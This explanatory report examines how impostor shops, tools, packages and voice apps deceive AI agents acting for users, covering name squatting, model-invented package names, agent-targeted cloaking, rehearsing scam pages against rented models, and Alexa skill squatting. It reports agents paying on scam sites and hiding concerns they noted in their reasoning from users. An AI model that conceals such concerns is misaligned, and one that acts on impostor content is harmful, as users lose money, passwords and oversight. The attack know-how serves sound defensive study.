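# Impostors that target AI agents choosing on a user's behalf

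## What is an impostor aimed at an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task for a user by taking actions such as browsing websites, calling other programs, logging in to accounts and paying for things. An impostor is a website, shop, app, tool, software package or seller that passes itself off as another in order to be chosen instead of the real one. People have long had to watch for impostors such as fake bank pages and misspelled web addresses. When a person leaves the choice of shop or login page to an agent, an impostor only has to fool the agent, and the person may never see it.

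*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a chatbot, which can write a good travel plan, from an agent, which can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. By late 2026 such agents are ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and since 2 December they have come with a $20 monthly subscription instead of a $100 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Meta's Muse, which launched in September, searches for products, goes through the checkout and pays once the user has approved the total. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Walmart among the other companies with AI shoppers.

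### One errand, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular brand's running shoes, in a given size, for no more than $120, and then puts the phone away.

The agent first sends queries to a search engine, reads the results (including sponsored ones) and opens some of the shops' pages. The shops it finds depend partly on which ones let it in. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the home pages of 555 merchants with two browser profiles that openly declared themselves to be agents. Neither profile could read the page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), or at 29% of the retailers' sites. A good many genuine shops may therefore drop out before the agent compares any, while a fake shop has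 no reason to block it.

The agent's candidate set is the items it has found and is choosing among. Suppose there are five: the brand's own store, two large retailers, a marketplace seller, and a shop that displays the brand's name and logo but belongs to somebody else.

The agent may also have to choose software during its task, such as a tool that compares prices. Developers publish tools, packages and apps under names in public catalogues called registries. Each tool has a tool description, which the publisher writes and an agent reads when deciding which tool to use. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By the time of Kong and colleagues' survey, hundreds of other firms had adopted it, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

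Impersonation is possible because the publisher supplies both the name and the description. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), a program using MCP finds servers (the programs that offer tools) by reading their names and descriptions, without cryptographic proof of who runs them. An attacker can therefore pass for a well-known server by registering one under a similar name. Squatting means registering such a name, or one that people or machines are likely to produce by mistake, to receive traffic meant for the real thing. Typosquatting exploits misspellings of a domain or package name. Skill squatting exploits names that a voice assistant confuses with the name of a real voice app. Invented-name squatting, or slopsquatting, exploits package names or web addresses that language models make up. For MCP, *MCP-DPT* (2026) distinguishes squatting on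 a server's name, which routes tool calls and data through the attacker's machines, from squatting on the name of a single tool.

In the shoe example, the agent compares price, delivery time, returns policy and whatever else the five pages offer, then picks one and pays. OpenAI introduced a payment feature for Dots, called Wallet, in November 2026. According to Constantin, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, and the shop receives a substitute card number. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a similar approval step in Muse, which keeps comparing gifts after the user closes the app but still needs the user to approve each purchase separately.

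If the fifth shop has won, the user now sees the right shoes at a good price and has little reason to refuse. The substitute number protects the card, but the payment still goes to the impostor. And the approval step may not last in this form. OpenAI expects users to hand purchases over to their agents entirely in time, within limits on spending, category or period. (Shoppers may take some persuading. In a *Vogue* Business survey that Sataua cites, only 31% of respondents would outsource their shopping to an agent.)

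### Where the definition stops

An impostor has a false identity and is meant to be chosen in place of the real item. Several related practices meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

An honest seller may write an entire listing to get agents to choose it, but it is not an impostor, because it is who it claims to be and the buyer gets what the listing offers. A genuine site can also treat visitors badly through dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance or a hard-to-find cancel button. These can steer both agents and people, but they take effect after the site has been chosen and don't involve a false identity.

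Ordinary phishing also uses impostors, such as a fake bank page that arrives by email. Its maker designed it to look convincing to a person and to play on a person's worries. When an agent acts for the user, the same page has to deceive the agent.

An impostor may or may not use prompt injection, which is text placed in content that an agent reads and that the agent treats as an instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two advertisements for airline tickets at £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, which may be a lie. Only the first contains an injected instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would let the second through. Schlichtkrull calls the second kind an attack by content. He tested 19 language models on 60 made-up cases in which a research agent had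 to decide whether to pass a misleading document on to its user. Without any protection, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. Those were 2025 models summarising documents, so the percentages are weak evidence about shopping agents today, but they do show that attacks without injected instructions often succeeded against the models tested.

A fake shop is mostly an attack by content in this sense, since its name, logo and seals are false statements, not commands. Someone can also inject an instruction without any impostor, for example by leaving it in a review on a genuine site.

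A seller that persuades an agent to choose its product is not an impostor unless it misleads the agent about whose product it is. Suppose an unbranded seller offers plain running shoes under its own name, with a description so well suited to the agent that the agent prefers them to a brand's shoes. If the user asked for that brand, the agent has made a mistake, but the seller is not an impostor. It becomes one when the listing lets the agent believe that the shoes are the brand's. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, groups lookalike tool names with descriptions stuffed with search terms, because both exploit a selection process that favours the tool that seems most relevant. That grouping makes sense for someone defending the selection process, but it is too broad for someone deciding whom to ban from a registry, since it would include many publishers who promote their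 tools aggressively but honestly. Because both practices exploit the same selection process, experiments on what makes an agent prefer one honest listing to another are also evidence about impostors.

The second case is a fake shop that was built for people but that an agent happens to find. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents one from 2026. The top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels was an advertisement that redirected after about a second to another domain. The site there posed as a store run by the supermarket chain ALDI, with invented scarcity counters and trust seals that had no issuer. Google's own AI summary said that ALDI did not currently sell such a television. The store is plainly an impostor, although nothing suggests that its maker had agents in mind. An agent shopping for the same television would meet the same pages and could lose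 the same money. Such a shop therefore belongs in any estimate of what users stand to lose, but it is not evidence that criminals have begun to design for agents.

### Three chances, multiplied

For an impostor to take a user's money or password, three things have to happen in turn, and the chance of a loss on any one errand is their product:

chance of loss = chance that the impostor enters the candidate set × chance that the agent chooses it once it is there × chance that the agent then completes the action

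The second and third chances are conditional, each calculated only from the errands that got through the previous stage. The chances can therefore be multiplied even though the stages are related (a very convincing shop will probably do well at both of the later ones).

In an invented example, an impostor is among the candidates on 2% of errands, the agent picks it 60% of the time when it is there, and the agent completes the payment in 25% of those cases. Out of a million errands, 20,000 have the impostor among the candidates, 12,000 end with the agent choosing it, and 3,000 end in a loss, which is 0.3% of all errands (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.003).

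Halving any one of the three factors halves the losses, so a registry that halves an impostor's chance of reaching the candidate set prevents as many losses as an agent that completes the payment half as often. A single high percentage is a poor guide to the losses because they also depend on the other two factors. If the 60% and the 25% stay the same but the impostor reaches only one candidate set in 10,000, the losses fall from 3,000 per million errands to 15.

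Most experiments measure one factor and fix the others. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the attacker's item or the attacker otherwise reaches the goal. In studies of tool or product choice, the experimenters usually put the item into the candidate set themselves, so this rate measures only the second factor. The deception rate, which measures the third, is the share of trials on fraudulent sites in which the agent completes the harmful final action, such as paying or submitting a password. Wu and colleagues found deception rates between 11% and 35% across six models, but they started every trial with the agent already on the scam site, so their result does not show how often an agent would have arrived there.

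The third factor is easy to reduce by making the agent less useful. An agent that never pays anybody has a deception rate of zero, but it cannot buy shoes for its user. Tests of a defence therefore also need to count false refusals, meaning failures to complete a legitimate task, whether or not the agent says it is refusing.

For some impostors, the last two stages nearly merge. If an agent runs a tool as soon as it selects one, the third factor is close to 1, so any protection has to come earlier.

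### What changes when software chooses

In its report *Scamlexity*, Guardio, which sells scam protection, describes three ways deceiving an agent differs from deceiving a person. Guardio supports them with demonstrations but gives no rates, so they need checking against other work.

When an impostor targets an AI agent, the user never sees the warning signs. In a Guardio demonstration, an AI browser opened an email that claimed to come from a bank, followed the link and helped to fill in a phishing page, so the user had no chance to notice the odd sender address. Even when an agent notices something wrong, it may not tell the user. Wu and colleagues looked at 220 trials in which the agent noted a specific concern about the site shortly before going ahead anyway. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any message it wrote.

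An attacker can also hide the signs deliberately. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a site that detects agents and serves them a different page from the one people see, so a user who goes back to check finds nothing wrong. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that when sites on the open web treated self-declared agents differently, they mostly refused them access and only rarely changed the content.

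Guardio also raises the problem of scale. People fall for different things, but users of the same product may share a model, so a design that works on that model threatens all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, though only some of them use agents. Guardio's own test with a fake Walmart shop ended differently from run to run, so a successful design is better thought of as working at a similar rate on everyone who has the same model, not as working every time. Forlini reports that Dots now send different tasks to different models, so a product doesn't always use a single model.

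The remaining difference, which may matter most, is that an impostor can often rehearse against an agent in private. They can rent the same model, try a thousand versions of a shop page on it, and publish only the best. Testing a message meant to deceive people requires sending it to real people, and every attempt risks a report to the police or the bank. In the invented example, if rehearsal raises the second factor from 0.6 to 0.9 and the third from 0.25 to 0.5, losses rise from 3,000 to 9,000 per million errands.

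The rehearsal is never perfect, because the attacker's copy lacks the product's private instructions, its filters and the user's approval, and the company may replace the model next month. Rehearsing also does little to help with the first factor, getting into the candidate set, because an attacker can't make a private copy of Google's results page or of people's typing mistakes. That takes other methods, the oldest of which is to register a name that people are likely to type by mistake.

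## How do attackers exploit names that people mistype or models invent?

Many people make the same typing mistakes, so the most common misspellings of a popular web address steadily attract visitors. Agents rarely make typos, but their language models also repeat some mistakes.

### Lookalike domains

The table shows several ways a domain name can resemble YouTube's. Most of the examples come from *Hiding in Plain Sight* by Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017).

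| Kind of lookalike | Example | How a visitor ends up there |
|---|---|---|
| One-character edit | youtubee | Their finger slips |
| Wrong ending | youtube with .co for .com | They misremember the ending |
| Lookalike letters | y0utube, with a zero | They misread a link |
| Sound-alike | yewtube | They spell a name they have only heard |
| Added word | youtube-login | They take it for part of the real site |

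One-character edits alone give a squatter 476 variants of a six-letter name with no doubled letters, such as amazon. Domain names can use 37 characters (26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen, which can't come first or last). Dropping a character gives 6 new names, and swapping two neighbours gives 5. Replacing a character gives 6 × 36 = 216, less 2 that would begin or end with a hyphen, so 214. Inserting one gives 7 × 37 = 259, less 2 for the same reason and 6 duplicates (a second m looks the same whether it goes before or after the first), so 251. In general, such a name with n letters has 74n + 32 variants. Every other ending, such as .net, adds the same number of variants plus the correctly spelled name.

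Most possible misspellings of a web address are unlikely typos, so in *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (2015), Agten, Joosen and colleagues studied only five likely kinds: a missing dot after "www", a missing letter, a doubled letter, two swapped letters, and a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. These typos produced 28,179 names for the 500 most popular websites, about 56 per site. Their crawler opened those names every day from April to October 2013. On an average day squatters were using 10,510 of them, or 21 per site, and 477 of the 500 sites had at least one squatter. The owners of only 156 sites had registered any misspellings to protect themselves.

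Typosquatting, the registration of mistyped domain names, was already well organised in 2006. That year, in *Strider Typo-Patrol*, Wang, Beck and colleagues removed the dot after "www" from the addresses of the 10,000 most popular sites and opened the results. They found 5,094 of these names in use, and six companies that fill empty domains with advertisements served 59% of those. The researchers then applied all five of their typo types to 30 popular sites and 30 frequent phishing targets. They found that 71% of the names based on the popular sites were active, as were 42% of those based on the phishing targets. One squatter owned 18% of the active names across all three scans.

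These squatters mostly earned money from advertising. Registering a name cost as little as $7 a year, and by Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb, a page of advertisements covered that cost if it drew between one visitor every two days and two visitors a day. Each visitor was therefore worth roughly one to four cents, so a squatter needed many names to earn much. Agten and colleagues found that 51% of the pages they collected contained only advertisements. Another 7% earned commissions, typically by sending visitors on to the real site with a tag that credited the squatter for the referral, so the site paid for visitors who were already trying to reach it. About 5% forwarded visitors elsewhere, sometimes to a competitor, and 2.4% were scams. Agten and colleagues found no phishing pages for the three banks on their list.

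So the typical victim of a mistyped address lost a few seconds. The risk to agents may be greater, because they have little reason to click on advertisements. If agents make up more of the visitors, the pages that still make money will be those where a visitor can log in or buy something. Squatters can also change a page at any time. One misspelling of YouTube switched between advertisements, commission abuse and scams from one visit to the next.

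Misspelled domains receive misdirected email as well as web visits. A team that included Christin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, registered 76 such domains and received millions of emails in a little over seven months, although most were spam.

An impostor can also add words to a brand's name, which doesn't depend on a typing mistake. Kintis and colleagues searched 468 billion records of domain lookups, covering almost six years, for names that contained one of 268 trademarks. They found 2.7 million such names, about 100 times as many as names with typos. The added words tended to fit the brand's line of business, and half of the names added no more than eight characters.

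Only 21,173 of the names, under 1%, appeared in the researchers' lists of known abuse. Many of the others may have been harmless, or many abusive names may have been missing from the lists. A fifth of the abusive names reached a public blacklist only about 100 days after they first appeared. Still, this kind of domain matters most to an agent that follows links, because the brand is spelled correctly and the extra word is one that the real company might well have used.

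### Misspelled packages

Programmers build software largely from ready-made packages, which they install by typing a command and the package's name. The main registries for these packages are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

For the bachelor's thesis *typosquatting package managers*, Tschacher (2016) uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and the Ruby language's registry under names that programmers might type by mistake. Each contained a small program that reported back to a university server and warned the user about the error. It ran on machines at 17,289 distinct internet addresses, in two periods that LWN, a news site for Linux developers, puts at roughly two months in total. PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses. A few of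 these installations may have been automatic copies made by other servers, but not enough to change the total much.

Installing the wrong package is much worse than opening the wrong web page. A browser runs a page's code inside a restricted environment, and a visitor who notices the mistake can close the tab. An installer could run code from the package straight away, with all the rights of the person who typed the command. In Python this happened through a setup file that every package contained, and in npm through an optional script that ran before installation. At least 43.6% of Tschacher's hosts ran his program with administrator rights, which would have given an attacker control of the whole machine. The last of the three chances from the previous section is close to 1 here, because the installation itself is the harmful action.

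Tschacher's most successful names relied on wrong guesses rather than typos. The average package reached 92 addresses, but one called urllib2 reached 3,929 in under two weeks. A module built into Python has that name, so there was nothing to install, and nobody had registered the name. Another package, bs4, was installed 366 times a day. Python code loads the popular package beautifulsoup4 under that shorter name, and people assumed they could install it under the same one. Both errors are sensible for people who half remember how the software works, and language models make errors of this kind too.

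### Packages that models invent

When models write programs, some of the packages they name don't exist. Registering such names is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

The main early measurement is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), who gave 16 models requests for Python and JavaScript code. Some requests were popular questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of the most downloaded packages. In 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open-source models invented 21.7%, producing 205,474 distinct invented names. Rates varied widely between models. Socket, a software security company, lists GPT-4 Turbo at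 3.59% and two CodeLlama models at more than a third.

The researchers also took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented packages came back every time. This figure applies only to requests that had already gone wrong once, which are the ones a squatter would look for.

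Squatters have to register specific names, so they benefit from errors that recur. The traffic to one name is the number of requests that might go wrong multiplied by the chance that a request produces that exact name. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a model for the same sort of tool. If the model invents a different package each time, no single name is worth registering, but if 10% of its answers contain the same invented name, whoever registers it can expect up to 10,000 installations a month.

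An attacker learns slowly how often people make each typo. Tschacher's program collected past installation commands from 1,454 of the machines it reached, which revealed other common mistakes, but an attacker can do this only after getting onto the machines. Measuring how often a model invents a name only requires querying the model repeatedly. If an invented name turns up in 20 of 200 answers, its true rate is probably between 6% and 14%, which is accurate enough to decide whether to register it. Churilov estimates that sending about 40,000 requests to each of five models costs $1,160. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect frequently invented names from mainstream models at scale instead of guessing which names people will confuse.

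Rehearsal can therefore help an attacker with the first of the three chances after all, because only the name matters when an agent takes it from the model's memory. The agent may have no set of candidates to choose from. It writes down one name and fetches whatever is registered under it.

### Have newer models stopped inventing packages?

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same requests and five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. DeepSeek, the open model, was no longer much worse than the commercial ones, but the best of the five only matched GPT-4 Turbo's result from two years earlier.

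These figures come from Churilov's revision of November 2026, which checks each name against the live registries. Earlier versions used old package lists and counted correct code as wrong when a package's import name differs from its install name, as with bs4. Correcting this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Older studies that relied on lists may have similar errors. But the new models' training data could have included the old requests, which would make the models look better than they are.

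All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but by Churilov's counts they account for 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once, though registries refuse some of the names. Churilov suggests that the overlap comes partly from tutorials, which often refer to packages by informal names, because all the companies train on the same ones.

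*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It reran requests from real chatbot conversations and found that newer models invented fewer packages and tended not to repeat the names they invented. This is compatible with Churilov's results. Most of the distinct names in Churilov's data are also rare, but a squatter can register just a few of the common ones.

Of the 104 shared invented names, 54 are one edit away from the name of a real package. Some of these matches are bound to be coincidences, since PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million. Even so, a filter for misspellings would catch many invented names without needing any information about language models.

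### Login pages that models suggest

A user who asks a chatbot where to log in faces the same problem with web addresses. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test with models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The testers asked for the login pages of 50 brands in everyday language, for example by saying they had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of the domains (66%). Another 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

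Netcraft's test counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one user in three could land on a site the brand doesn't own. If the models gave a bank's real address 99 times and a wrong one once, the test would count one right domain and one wrong one, an apparent error rate of 50%. The share of wrong answers may well have been much lower than 34%. An attacker also couldn't have registered all 28 of the inactive domains, because the parked ones already had owners. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) dates the test to July 2025 and notes that Netcraft sells protection against phishing. The models tested are now old, so the current rate is unknown, and the test is best taken as evidence that models can invent login addresses.

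Regional banks and credit unions were more exposed than global brands, presumably because they appear less often in training data. Few people know these institutions' real addresses by heart.

In Netcraft's other example, somebody asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login address of the bank Wells Fargo. The top link led to a fake page that Perplexity had found on a free hosting service, not an address it had invented. Looking up an address may keep an agent from inventing one, but the agent then depends on the quality of the search results.

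### Does looking a name up solve the problem?

Most of these experiments tested a model's memory, but an agent can search a registry or read documentation before it installs anything. There is some evidence that this helps. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight weak models, some of them very small. In Python, they invented 24.7% of the packages they named without assistance, but 11.5% when a retrieval system supplied relevant information first. Stronger models might make better use of retrieval.

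Checking that a package exists does not protect an agent once an attacker has registered the name. Before that, an invented name does little harm because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. Afterwards, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error message. For this reason, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented even if it exists, provided that somebody first registered it after the model's training data ended.

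Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names on PyPI that a recent paper gave as examples of invented packages. All four existed. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The real tabula formats text tables and hasn't changed since 2012, and the user needs tabula-py instead. No attacker was involved, but a check that the package exists would have approved the wrong one. Measurements of "invented" packages don't count this kind of error, so they understate how often models name the wrong package.

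Agents don't always look, either. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied requests to download a project from GitHub, where programmers publish code. A project's address there includes its owner's account name, which users seldom remember, so they give the agent only the project's name. The models they tested got the owner wrong for 92% of recent popular projects. Those projects are new enough to be missing from much of the training data, and a wrong owner's name is often one that an attacker can register. (*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found something similar in the Go language, where package names are web addresses: in its tests more than half of the GitHub addresses that models produced were inventions.)

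The researchers then registered such an address and gave the request to working products. The coding agent Windsurf fetched the researchers' copy in all 20 trials, the command-line version of Cursor in 17, Cline in 11 and Google's Gemini CLI in 10. The main version of Cursor and GitHub's Copilot each did so in 7. In a related test with add-ons, the personal assistants OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw each fetched the impostor in at least 8 of 10 trials. All of these agents had internet access and could have looked for the right address first.

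These rates are close to a worst case. The researchers tested the coding agents mainly on a single project, and chose a false address that models were likely to produce. They ran few trials, and several of the products have since moved to newer models. Still, the experiment shows that an agent that can check a name may rely on memory instead, and that this varies a lot between products.

Documentation can also direct agents to names that an attacker could register. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents how to use the site's products. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unregistered names in such files on 120 domains. The researchers registered some of the names, and agents inside company networks installed their code. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked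 in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that an agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted the researchers' server in less than an hour. In these cases the mistake was in the instructions, so an agent was at greater risk if it followed them carefully than if it ignored them.

### Have registered inventions done harm?

Experiments leave little doubt that people and agents will install a package with an invented name once someone publishes it. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under a name that models had invented, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts include automatic copies and security scanners, so the number of programmers was smaller. But Spracklen and colleagues note that other people's projects also included the package.

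Evidence of real attacks is thinner. Churilov checked the 2,282 invented names in November 2026 and found that somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%) within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed, one was empty and one was a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. At least 23 more names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the experiment began. The packages' creators may have been exploiting names that models invented, or ordinary typosquatters whose package names later turned up in training data.

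Churilov's list of the most widely shared invented names became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed online for six months. If attackers were watching for such lists, they should have registered the published names faster than the unpublished ones. They registered 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, which is about the same rate. This gives no sign of a rush to register the published names, although the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and hardly anyone may have seen the list (one archived copy had 20 downloads).

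Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, reports a near miss. A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn. The model had made the name up, and an attacker had registered it and added malicious code. The engineer followed a company rule to check such packages by hand, saw that the project was a few days old with almost no downloads, and stopped. This is a second-hand account, and nobody lost anything. (The "nearly one in five" in the title comes from the 2024 study, with its many weak open-source models, and is about four times too high for the models that Churilov tested.)

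None of these cases has a confirmed victim. In Churilov's figures, between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained at least one invented package, and people later registered 1.1% of the invented names. If the registered names come up about as often as the others, roughly two to four answers in 10,000 would now point to a package that somebody has since registered, and most of those packages may be harmless. That is a small risk for a person who asks for code a few times a week, but a company whose agents write and install code all day could reach 10,000 answers in a week.

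## What happened when voice assistants chose the app?

Voice assistants chose apps for people several years before AI agents did. Amazon's Alexa runs mainly on smart speakers. Many of them have no screen, so a user asks for an app by name and never sees a list of candidates. By November 2017, Amazon's store held 23,758 of these apps, which it calls skills, and outside developers had made 19,670 of them.

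### From a spoken request to a running app

In the request "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride", "Alexa" wakes the speaker, "ask" signals that the user wants a skill, and "Lyft" is the skill's invocation name, which can differ from its name in the store. The speaker sends the recording to Amazon's servers, where software turns it into text and looks for a skill with a matching invocation name. Amazon then forwards the text to a web server that the skill's developer runs. That server sends back a reply, which Alexa reads out in the same voice it uses for Amazon's own skills.

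Until April 2017, Alexa users had to enable a skill before using it, much as people install an app on a phone. After that, they only had to say its name, according to *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018). This made skills easier to use, but it removed a step at which users might have looked at the listing. Any user's request could now launch any published skill, so an attacker only had to get a skill into the store and have Alexa match the request to it.

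Amazon let multiple skills share the same invocation name. In *Dangerous Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues counted 66 skills called "cat facts". Google, whose assistant had about 1,000 third-party apps at the time, did not allow duplicate names.

### Names that Alexa misheard

Skill squatting exploits errors in the first step, converting speech to text. The user says the right name but the assistant transcribes it incorrectly, whereas typosquatting relies on the user's mistake.

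To find out whether Alexa's errors were regular enough to exploit, Kumar and colleagues built a skill that simply returned the text it received. They played it 11,460 recordings of 188 single words, spoken by 60 people from six dialect regions of the United States. They played each recording 50 times, because Alexa sometimes transcribed the same recording differently. In January 2018 Alexa got 68.9% of the attempts right. (Single words are harder than sentences, which provide context, so this understates its everyday accuracy.)

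Many of the errors were too scattered to be useful to an attacker. Alexa turned "unadvised" into 147 different things. But it got 24 words wrong more than half the time, and for each of them one wrong answer made up more than half of the errors. In eight cases the word and the wrong answer sound the same, such as "sail" and "sale", and in ten they differ by a single sound, such as "luck" and "lock".

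The researchers then tested whether such errors would open the wrong skill. They used half of the speakers to find 27 words with predictable errors. For each word, they built two skills in Amazon's private test environment, one named with the real word and the other with the usual mistake. When they played recordings of the other speakers asking for the real skill, the impostor opened at least once for 25 of the 27 words (92.6%, although the paper's introduction gives 91.7%).

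For 18 of the words, the impostor opened instead of the requested app more than half the time, and the median rate was 68%. "Call" opened every time a speaker asked for "Coal", while "Maine" opened for only 3% of requests for "Main".

Transcription errors did not always predict which skill would open. Alexa nearly always transcribed "boil" as "Boyle", yet a skill named Boyle never opened when a speaker asked for Boil. An attacker therefore has to test each name, and could do so in the developer environment without publishing anything.

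Most skills offer little worth stealing, but some belong to banks. In a later article, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) reported that a test skill called "Am X" opened every time in place of American Express's "Amex" skill. Alexa can show a card in the user's phone app, so the impostor could display a login prompt almost identical to the real one, though the user would still have had to type in the password.

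An attacker also doesn't need recordings of every brand name. The researchers used the sounds that Alexa confused in the 188 words to predict errors for 12,869 other words, and were correct for 3,606 of them. With the same method, they estimated that 72.5% of the skill names in the store could in theory be squatted on. The true share is probably much lower, since most of the single-word predictions were wrong.

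Some errors affected mainly one group of speakers. The researchers called exploiting these errors "spear skill squatting", after spear phishing, which targets chosen people. They tested 11 word pairs aimed at a region and 12 aimed at men or women. The impostor's success rate in the target group differed significantly from its rate among all speakers for 8 of the regional pairs and 10 of the gender pairs. In one of the clearest cases, saying "Fade" opened "Feed" 59% of the time for speakers from the Mid-Atlantic region and 15% of the time overall. There were only ten speakers per region, so a few unusual voices could explain some of the differences.

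Zhang and colleagues had 20 people read out the names of 100 Alexa skills and 100 Google Assistant skills. For the average person, Alexa misheard 45 names every time and Google Assistant misheard 6. These errors were usually harmless because the assistant still opened the right skill if no other skill had the misheard name. But when the researchers registered impostor skills under misheard names in test mode, more than half of those they tried opened every time. Invented package names likewise become dangerous once someone registers them.

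### Polite requests and the longest match

The second step, matching the text to a skill, also had a weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that both assistants chose the longest skill name that matched the request. "Alexa, open Capital One please" would normally open the bank's skill. But if somebody published a skill called "Capital One Please", Alexa would open that one instead because its name was a longer match, even though Alexa had transcribed every word correctly.

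The researchers asked 156 smart speaker owners for examples of their own requests. Among those who gave valid examples, half of the Amazon users and 41% of the Google users said "please" in at least one. The researchers then chose ten real skills on each assistant and tested impostors with slightly longer names.

| Added to the real name | Impostors opened by Alexa | Impostors opened by Google Assistant |
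|---|---|---|
| "please" after it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "the" before it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "my" before it | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "app" after it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "plese" after it | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| "mai" before it | Not tested | 10 of 10 |

Google apparently filtered out names with some of these extra words, but it matched them by spelling, so a misspelled word that sounds the same when a user says it could get through.

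The researchers also tried the attack on the public. The most reviewed skill in Amazon's store was "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds", which users opened by saying "sleep sounds". The researchers published four harmless skills that imitated it, and in a month these received 21,308 commands from 2,699 users.

That number may include people who wanted the skill called "soothing sleep sounds". A three-week comparison with the researchers' control skill, "incredible fast sleep", is more informative, because people were unlikely to open the control by accident. Users of "sleep sounds please" quit immediately about ten times as often as users of the control (0.61 such sessions per user against 0.06). They also made twice as many requests that the skill didn't understand. Across the imitations, more than a fifth of such requests were for sounds that only the original offered. Some users had clearly ended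 up in the wrong skill, although the data don't show how many.

A slightly different name also attracted more users than an exact copy. In the three weeks, "sleep sounds please" attracted 325 users, while a skill with the original's exact name, "sleep sounds", attracted 109. The longest-match rule probably explains this, since it sent every polite request to the longer name, while the exact copy had to compete with the original.

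### When the impostor is already running

Zhang and colleagues distinguish voice squatting, in which the assistant launches the wrong skill, from voice masquerading, in which a running skill pretends to be something else. The user may have opened the masquerading skill on purpose and under its own name, so better name matching does not prevent this attack.

One form of masquerading exploited users' mistaken belief that they could switch skills by asking for another one. While a skill was running, Alexa passed nearly everything the user said to that skill. A request for a different skill therefore went to the first one, which could pretend to be the second and ask for personal details. About a quarter of the people surveyed had tried to switch this way. In the live test, 52 of 9,582 requests were attempts to open another skill, and some users swore at Alexa when the attempt failed.

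A skill could also pretend to close. On Alexa, the skill itself had to act on the word "stop", and only "exit" forced it to end. Of the Amazon users surveyed, 91% said "stop" and 14% said "exit". A malicious skill could say goodbye, play silence and stay open for more than three minutes, or longer if people kept talking nearby, and it would receive a transcript of what they said. Most people (78%) decided that a skill had finished because it said goodbye or went quiet, and the skill controlled both signals.

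Google's assistant announced each new app with a set phrase and a special sound. The researchers recorded these and played them from their own app, and participants didn't notice the difference.

### What the stores let through

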